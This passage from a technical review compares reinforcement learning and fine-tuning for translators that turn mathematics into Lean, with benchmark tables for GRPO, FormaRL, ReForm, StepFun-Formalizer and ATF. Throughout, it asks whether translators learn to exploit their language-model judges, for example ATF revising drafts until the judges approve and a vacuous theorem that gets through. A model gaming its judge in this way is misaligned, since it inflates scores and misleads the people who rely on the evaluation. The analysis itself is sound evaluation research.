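Several other evaluations from 2026 look relevant, but none tests whether reinforcement learning taught a translator to exploit its judge. In *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians wrote and audited all 341 target statements, and AI agents only have to prove them. A program checks that each agent proved exactly the original statement. Feng and colleagues test eight judge models but no translators. Their results suggest limits to what a second judge can add. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, found all the defects in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, although identifying each defect is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

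*FaithformBench* (2026) tests whether translations of mathematical reasoning preserve its errors. It includes StepFun-Formalizer and the Goedel, Herald and Kimina translators. Goedel had the lowest false-negative rate but the highest false-positive rate, apparently because it often silently corrected invalid statements. StepFun-Formalizer came second overall. Its training reward came from equivalence proofs in Lean, so it had no language-model judge to exploit.

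The same limitation applies to Zhang and colleagues' tests of eight systems, including StepFun-Formalizer and Kimina-Autoformalizer. A statement passed only if both judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, graded it at least 9 out of 10. People reviewed output only from the group's own agent and Aristotle. For the other systems, two AI models reviewed the compiling statements that the judges had rejected, and classed 79% of StepFun-Formalizer's and 96% of Kimina-Autoformalizer's as real translation errors. Nobody checked the statements that the judges accepted from these systems, which is where errors caused by an exploited judge would appear.

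Zhang and colleagues had an expert check a sample of the accepted statements from their own agent, and the expert confirmed 67 of 70. Reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 for Aristotle, so about 4% of the accepted statements were wrong in each case. The agent is GPT-5.2 with a set of tools and was not trained on the judges' verdicts, so about 4% of the statements that judges this strict accept can be wrong even when the model has not learned to exploit them.

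A similar audit of translators trained with reinforcement learning would be far more sensitive than the reviews of FormaRL and ReForm, because it would measure wrongly accepted statements directly. Suppose people checked 100 accepted statements from a translator trained on a judge and 100 from an equally accurate translator not trained on one. If 15% of the first group and 4% of the second were wrong, the audit would detect the difference about three times in four. For a judge that accepts half of all compiling statements, that difference is an inflation of five to six points, about a quarter of the smallest inflation that FormaRL's manual review could reliably have detected.

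## Controlled comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can contribute little to an autoformalizer's score, even when the score reflects real translation ability. Most of these systems also went through supervised fine-tuning, and their developers often changed the data, starting model and training method at the same time. A clean test would change only the training method. None of the published comparisons quite does this, but some come much closer than others.

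### One model trained in six ways

Su and colleagues at Osmosis AI ran the most closely controlled experiment. All six models are versions of Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode switched off. For supervised fine-tuning they used 20,000 pairs from four public collections, mostly contest problems. For GRPO they used about 16,000 problems from the same collections, with eight outputs per problem. The reward was the score Gemini Flash 3 gave the output after comparing it with a reference, or 0 if the output didn't compile. They also varied how many of the GRPO problems the model had already seen during fine-tuning: none, 30% or all.

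Some problems ask for a value, such as the sum of k²/2ᵏ over all positive whole numbers k. The reference includes the answer, 6, but the problem doesn't, so a translator would have to solve the problem before it could write a matching statement. The group therefore extracted such answers from the references and added them to the prompts, as in "Show that the answer is 6". Without this step, GRPO alone produced consistently poor translations of these problems.

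In the next table, an output is "faithful" if it compiled and Gemini scored it at least 0.7. Compile rates are for one attempt, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | Gaokao-Formal: compile | Faithful, 1 / 8 attempts | PutnamBench: compile | Faithful, 1 / 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 10.2 / 19.4 | 11.3 | 3.3 / 7.7 |
| SFT | 61.8 | 41.0 / 70.9 | 28.5 | 14.3 / 34.2 |
| GRPO alone | 50.9 | 28.1 / 40.2 | 36.1 | 11.9 / 19.2 |
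| SFT, then GRPO on new problems | 77.6 | 51.4 / 72.7 | 47.9 | 23.6 / 43.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO with 30% overlap | 76.4 | 48.6 / 70.7 | 46.4 | 22.9 / 38.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO on the same problems | 62.9 | 40.6 / 69.9 | 29.1 | 14.7 / 34.8 |

GRPO alone was clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning, and the gap grew with more attempts. On Gaokao-Formal, seven more attempts raised the fine-tuned model's score by 30 points but the GRPO model's by only 12, so the GRPO model's attempts must have been much more alike.

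The best results came from fine-tuning followed by GRPO on new problems. With one attempt per problem, GRPO added 10.4 points on Gaokao-Formal and 9.3 on PutnamBench. With eight attempts, it added only 1.8 points on Gaokao-Formal but still 8.8 on PutnamBench. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on Gaokao-Formal problems it could already translate within a few tries, whereas on PutnamBench, which is harder, it enabled the model to translate problems it had previously failed in all eight attempts.

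This is good evidence that GRPO can improve a fine-tuned translator, but it doesn't show that GRPO beats more fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model learned from 20,000 references. The best model learned from those and then from 16,000 more, because the judge scored each output against a reference. The group did not train the obvious control, a model fine-tuned on all 36,000 pairs. It also trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

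### Why repeated problems taught the model nothing

GRPO on problems from the fine-tuning set changed almost nothing. Su and colleagues suggest that the rewards on these problems were already close to their maximum. They also list reward normalization as disabled, which may mean that they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If so, two outputs with scores of 0.9 and 1 would get advantages of −0.05 and +0.05 instead of −1 and +1, and a problem that the model already translates well would have very little effect on training.

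The training curves don't fit this explanation well. If familiar problems earn high rewards, the run with full overlap should have had the highest average reward, but the run with 30% overlap did. The group's other, simpler explanation is that new problems expose the model to more mathematics. Counting both stages, the three combined models saw about 36,000, 31,200 and 20,000 different problems, and those that saw more scored higher.

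StepFun-Formalizer, by contrast, improved when Wu and colleagues applied GRPO to the same 5,800 problems they had just used for fine-tuning. Because their equivalence test is strict, the average reward started at only 0.232, which left the model plenty of room to improve on familiar problems. The model also wrote out its reasoning, which probably made its outputs more varied. Overlap between the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning problems therefore seems harmful mainly when it leaves little variation in the rewards. Developers can test for this directly, as Chen and colleagues did for ReForm when they sampled eight translations of each candidate problem and chose a set with a wide range of pass rates.

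### A wider gap without less faithful translations

The compile-semantic gap is the share of outputs that compile minus the share that compile and are faithful. On Gaokao-Formal, it grew from 20.8 to 26.2 points when fine-tuning was followed by GRPO on new problems. The gap grows whenever more outputs compile and the faithful fraction of them stays the same, so the increase does not by itself show that the translator learned to satisfy the compiler at the expense of meaning. The next table gives the gap in percentage points and then the percentage of compiling outputs that the judge found faithful.

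| Translator | Gaokao-Formal | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9.7 / 51 | 8.0 / 29 |
| SFT | 20.8 / 66 | 14.2 / 50 |
| GRPO alone | 22.8 / 55 | 24.2 / 33 |
| SFT, then GRPO on new problems | 26.2 / 66 | 24.3 / 49 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 39.6 / 53 | 16.7 / 69 |
| Mathesis | 34.3 / 59 | 20.0 / 68 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the fraction of compiling outputs that were faithful, and GRPO after it did not change that fraction. GRPO's entire gain of 10.4 points came from more outputs compiling. The additional compiling outputs probably include translations of harder problems, so holding the fraction steady may represent some progress, but GRPO mainly improved the model's ability to write valid Lean.

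Su and colleagues emphasize that the translators with the highest compile rates tend to have the largest gaps. This is true of Kimina-Autoformalizer and Mathesis on Gaokao-Formal, where their compiling outputs were also less faithful than the fine-tuned model's. On PutnamBench the pattern breaks down. The two translators compiled most often there too, but their gaps were smaller than that of the group's best model, and their compiling outputs were the most faithful of all. (The group sampled from them at a lower temperature than from its own models, which usually raises scores with one attempt, so these comparisons are rough.)

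In Su and colleagues' experiment, Gemini Flash 3 both gave the rewards and evaluated the results, which could favor the models trained with GRPO. The problem is more direct in Shebzukhov's comparison, where reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on the same similarity score that served as its reward. The risk in Su and colleagues' experiment is limited because GRPO also raised the compile rate, which Lean measures exactly, by 15.8 points on Gaokao-Formal. The gain in faithful outputs would be entirely false only if the judge had wrongly approved about two thirds of the additional compiling outputs, despite having a reference for comparison. A smaller inflation is possible, and the group did not compare the judge with human reviewers.

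Based on the published errors, the judge appears to catch gross failures. One Putnam problem is to find the number of regions that n great circles in general position make on a sphere, which is n² − n + 2. A model left out the geometry and stated that n² − n + 2 equals n² − n + 2, and the judge gave this 0. Adding the answers to prompts makes such a shortcut easier because the model can copy the formula, so the method depends on the judge not rewarding it.

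A second problem asks for a proof that, for positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, the limit superior of n((1 + aₙ₊₁)/aₙ − 1) is at least 1. The model replaces this with the claim that the expression converges to 1, which is much stronger and false. It also misplaces a bracket, so that only aₙ₊₁ is divided by aₙ. The explanation published with the score of 0.1 mentions the convergence but not the bracket.

### FormaRL against 25,200 pairs

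Huang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (FormaRL) on two starting models. They fine-tuned each model for two epochs on 25,200 pairs from Lean Workbook. FormaRL used only its 859 problems without reference formalizations, plus the short warm-up for DeepSeek-Math. The table gives the percentage of the 1,000 uproof problems with an output that compiled, then the percentage with an output that both compiled and passed the judge.

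| Starting model | Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SFT | 20.4 / 7.5 | 52.3 / 15.8 | 63.6 / 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | FormaRL | 18.6 / 9.6 | 62.2 / 29.8 | 66.7 / 33.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | SFT | 21.2 / 7.8 | 54.7 / 17.0 | 66.4 / 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | FormaRL | 14.4 / 8.6 | 46.1 / 22.8 | 57.7 / 27.2 |
| RAutoformalizer | None | 14.1 / 6.2 | 48.0 / 20.0 | 65.2 / 24.4 |
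| RAutoformalizer | FormaRL | 20.1 / 11.9 | 44.8 / 21.9 | 53.4 / 25.7 |

With one attempt, FormaRL beats fine-tuning by 21 problems out of 1,000 in one comparison and by eight in the other, and either lead could be due to chance. With 16 attempts, its lead for Qwen2.5-Coder grows to 124 problems. Even the version that Huang and colleagues trained with the weaker judge scored 31.3%, ten percentage points more than fine-tuning.

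This time the gain is in faithfulness. With 16 attempts, the two models produced compiling outputs for about the same share of problems, but the judge approved 50% of the FormaRL model's and 33% of the fine-tuned model's. For DeepSeek-Math the figures are 47% and 34%. The group judges only the first output that compiles, so extra attempts help a model only by giving it more problems with a compiling output. FormaRL's lead grows with the number of attempts because its compiling outputs are more often faithful.

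The judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole lead. People accepted 38.8% of the FormaRL model's compiling statements, which would put its true score with 16 attempts near 26%. Nobody reviewed the fine-tuned model's statements. If the judge overrated them by about 12 points, as it did for the two translators that people checked, that model's true score would be near 14%.

But the two kinds of training also used different problems. Lean Workbook consists mostly of contest mathematics, while FormaRL's problems included 371 undergraduate exercises from ProofNet, which may have helped it on uproof, an undergraduate test. The results on miniF2F offer some support for this explanation. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the base model, fine-tuning scored 56.4% on miniF2F's contest problems and FormaRL scored 57.6%, even though FormaRL had trained on them. With DeepSeek-Math, however, FormaRL led on miniF2F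 by 59.6% to 48.8%, so the choice of topics probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Although FormaRL used no reference formalizations, it learned from the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that judged the roughly 10,300 outputs the translator wrote during training. The Lean Workbook pairs had only passed a filter based on a much older and smaller model. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a model on its own outputs for the same 859 problems, keeping those that the compiler and DeepSeek-V3 approved. Huang and colleagues didn't test this, so some of FormaRL's advantage may come from better filtering, which expert iteration could also use.

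Adding 16,000 more pairs, however, might not have given Su and colleagues' model the gain that GRPO did. RAutoformalizer learned from 243,000 pairs, almost ten times as many as the fine-tuned models, and scored about the same on uproof. This is only weak evidence, because RAutoformalizer had a different starting model and different data.

Applying FormaRL to RAutoformalizer improved its score far more on ProofNet, whose problems were used in training, than on uproof. With one attempt per problem, the ProofNet score rose from 19.7% to 46.9%. The gain on uproof was smaller and had almost vanished by 16 attempts, much as GRPO's gain after fine-tuning faded on Gaokao-Formal.

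### Why GRPO alone won one comparison and lost the other

Reinforcement learning without a full round of fine-tuning beat fine-tuning in Huang and colleagues' experiment but lost to it by 13 points on Gaokao-Formal in Su and colleagues'. Too little training doesn't obviously explain the loss, because Su and colleagues' model generated about 128,000 outputs during GRPO, 12 times as many as FormaRL, although the group thinks that its training had not fully converged. The choice of judge doesn't obviously explain it either, because any bias from using Gemini for both reward and evaluation should have helped GRPO.

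The fine-tuning data probably matters most. Su and colleagues sampled their four collections and found that 87% to 93% of the statements compiled with a recent version of Mathlib. Their fine-tuning pairs also resembled the Gaokao problems in level and style. Huang and colleagues' pairs came from one collection with known errors and were less similar to the test problems. Fine-tuning compares better with reinforcement learning when its examples are clean and similar to the problems the translator will be used on.

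The difference in rewards may also help explain why, among outputs that compiled, those from Su and colleagues' GRPO model were less faithful than the fine-tuned model's, whereas FormaRL's were more faithful. When a model rarely writes a correct statement, Su and colleagues' graded score can reinforce partly correct ones, while FormaRL's all-or-nothing reward does not. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has tested the two rewards on the same model.

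The starting models also differ, so neither result shows which method is better in general. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning is most useful where good pairs are scarce, as in undergraduate mathematics, and that it should follow fine-tuning where good pairs exist.

### What the last stage added to ReForm and StepFun-Formalizer

The papers on both reasoning translators compare each model before and after reinforcement learning. These comparisons show what reinforcement learning adds to each system, but they don't control for the later model's additional training. Chen and colleagues report the following scores, in percent, for the 8B version of ReForm, including results with two simplified versions of the reward.

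| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 85.2 | 62.3 | 49.4 | 30.0 |
| RL without the clip on returns | 84.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 26.7 |
| RL without rewards for critiques | 87.7 | 65.6 | 52.1 | 40.0 |
| Full RL | 87.7 | 65.6 | 57.3 | 46.7 |

The gain on PutnamBench is 7.9 points, or about 51 of 644 problems, which is too large to be chance. On miniF2F and ProofNet the model gained about six problems each. The gain on the AIME is 16.7 points, but that is only five of 30 problems.

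Most of the gain on PutnamBench depended on the reward's special design. When only the final statement earned a reward, as in FormaRL, the score rose by 2.7 points, which could be noise. Without the clip that keeps returns from accumulating, the model ended up slightly worse on all four benchmarks than before reinforcement learning. A flawed reward calculation can therefore cancel the benefit of reinforcement learning even if the checks are sound.

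ReForm's outputs also doubled in length during this stage. Chen and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned model the same number of tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better judgment rather than longer outputs.

Wu and colleagues tested the 7B StepFun-Formalizer every 50 steps during GRPO training. Over 450 steps, the share of single outputs that were equivalent to the reference rose from 25.8% to 30.3% on average across their three benchmarks. The average counts each problem equally, and 425 of the 699 problems are from FormalMATH-Lite. Most of the training problems came from the same collection as that benchmark, so the gain may be concentrated there. If all of it were, the FormalMATH-Lite score would have risen by about seven points and the other two scores would not have changed.

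### A translator that calls the checks while it writes

Guo and colleagues, from Peking University and the company Meituan, avoided online reinforcement learning. Their translator, Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback (ATF), can send a draft to the Lean compiler and, once it compiles, to two judge models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which must both approve it. If the draft fails either check, ATF uses the error messages or the judges' feedback to revise it, then sends it back to the compiler first. It stops when the draft passes both checks.

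Training had three stages. In the first, the group fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 24,000 examples of this process written by Claude 4 Sonnet. The group did not train the model to predict the tools' replies, because it might then have started inventing them. The second stage was expert iteration. In each round, the model translated new problems, and the group added the successful attempts with fewer than eight revisions to the training set, then retrained the original Qwen3-32B on the whole set.

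After that, the model sometimes repeated the same mistake several times in a row. The group used DPO to discourage this, with 10,000 pairs of attempts at the same problem. The preferred attempt y_w in each pair had at least three fewer revisions than the rejected attempt y_l. For each pair, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

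Here π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is the frozen copy, β is 0.1 and α is 0.3. The first part decreases as the preferred attempt becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even if both become less likely. The second part prevents this by rewarding a high probability for the preferred attempt.

Guo and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO because the model seldom failed after expert iteration, which left few of its own samples to use as negative examples. Their reasoning holds if the GRPO reward depends only on success. If 95% of outputs succeed, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no failure and have no effect on the model. But the DPO pairs differ in the number of revisions, and a GRPO reward that fell with each revision would also have varied between successful outputs. They did not try GRPO, so their results don't show which algorithm is better for this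 purpose.

The next table gives the percentage of translations judged faithful, with one attempt per problem. In each cell, the first figure comes from the two judges and the second from human experts, who checked 100 problems per benchmark.

| Translator | FormalMATH-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 64.8 / 70 | 46.0 / 59 | 14.0 / 7 |
| StepFun-Formalizer, 32B | 73.1 / 75 | 49.7 / 57 | 25.5 / 18 |
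| Goedel-Formalizer-V2, 32B | 85.4 / 92 | 79.7 / 81 | 36.3 / 22 |
| ATF, 32B | 94.5 / 95 | 89.8 / 85 | 65.4 / 49 |

ATF ranked first with both the judges and the experts. On the first two benchmarks, it led Goedel-Formalizer-V2 by 9 and 10 points with the judges but by 3 and 4 points with the experts, and the experts' leads are within the margin of error for samples of this size. On CombiBench, it led by 29 points with the judges and 27 with the experts, so it does have an advantage on combinatorics.

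On every benchmark, the judges were more lenient toward ATF, relative to the experts, than toward any other translator. One reason is that ATF revises its drafts until these same judges approve, and it trained on attempts that they had approved. On CombiBench, the experts accepted 49 of ATF's 90 compiling statements. Even if the judges approved every faithful statement, their total implies that they also approved at least 46% of the unfaithful ones. The same calculation gives at least 34% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2 and 12% for Kimina-Autoformalizer. Better translators may make subtler mistakes, so the differences don't prove that ATF exploited the judges. All three figures are well above the 5.8% approval rate that Guo and colleagues measured on errors written by a language model.

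In the human review, three experts rated each statement independently, but they could see the judges' verdict and explanation and could ask Claude 4 for help. This would tend to pull their ratings towards the judges', especially for ATF, because the judges had usually approved its statements. It probably also inflated the reported correlation of 0.746 between experts and judges.

An example that Guo and colleagues present as a success shows that an approved formalization can still contain an error. A ladies' club has 100 members, each of whom has had tea with exactly 56 others. The 50 members of its Board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club can be split into two groups in which everyone has had tea with everyone else. ATF described the club as a graph G, with an edge between any two members who have had tea together. The compiler's message helped ATF correct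 a syntax error in its first draft. In the corrected draft, the condition on the Board S was `∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v`, meaning that every u in S has an edge to every v in S.

The judges approved this statement as exact, but the theorem is vacuous. It omits the hypothesis `u ≠ v`, so u and v can be the same member, and a `SimpleGraph` in Mathlib never has an edge from a vertex to itself. No set of 50 members can therefore satisfy the condition. A prover could derive `False` from the condition on the Board in a few steps, so the test for contradictory hypotheses would have caught the error.

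Later approvals are probably less reliable. The judges approved 69.5% of first submissions but only 8.8% of eighth submissions. If they wrongly approve 5.8% of unfaithful statements, little more than a third of the statements approved on the eighth attempt would be faithful. Expert iteration kept attempts with up to seven revisions, so some of these errors probably entered the training data.

Guo and colleagues also tested the model after each stage with some or all of the tools removed. Each cell gives the percentage of single attempts that the judges accepted, first for ProverBench and then for CombiBench.

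| Stage | No tools | Compiler only | Compiler and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | 51.3 / 16.1 | 68.0 / 27.1 | 84.3 / 42.4 |
| Expert iteration | 60.5 / 22.9 | 75.5 / 40.1 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| DPO | 60.9 / 23.7 | 75.7 / 41.7 | 89.8 / 65.4 |

Expert iteration improved the model far more than DPO did, but feedback from the compiler and judges helped more than either. Without that feedback, the finished model scored well below Goedel-Formalizer-V2 on both benchmarks. The compiler's contribution is easy to trust because its messages are accurate. The judges' feedback appears to add another 14 and 24 points on the two benchmarks, but a model that revises until certain judges approve will score higher with those judges whether or not its statements improve. The experts reviewed only the complete system, so how much the judges' feedback improved the statements is unknown.
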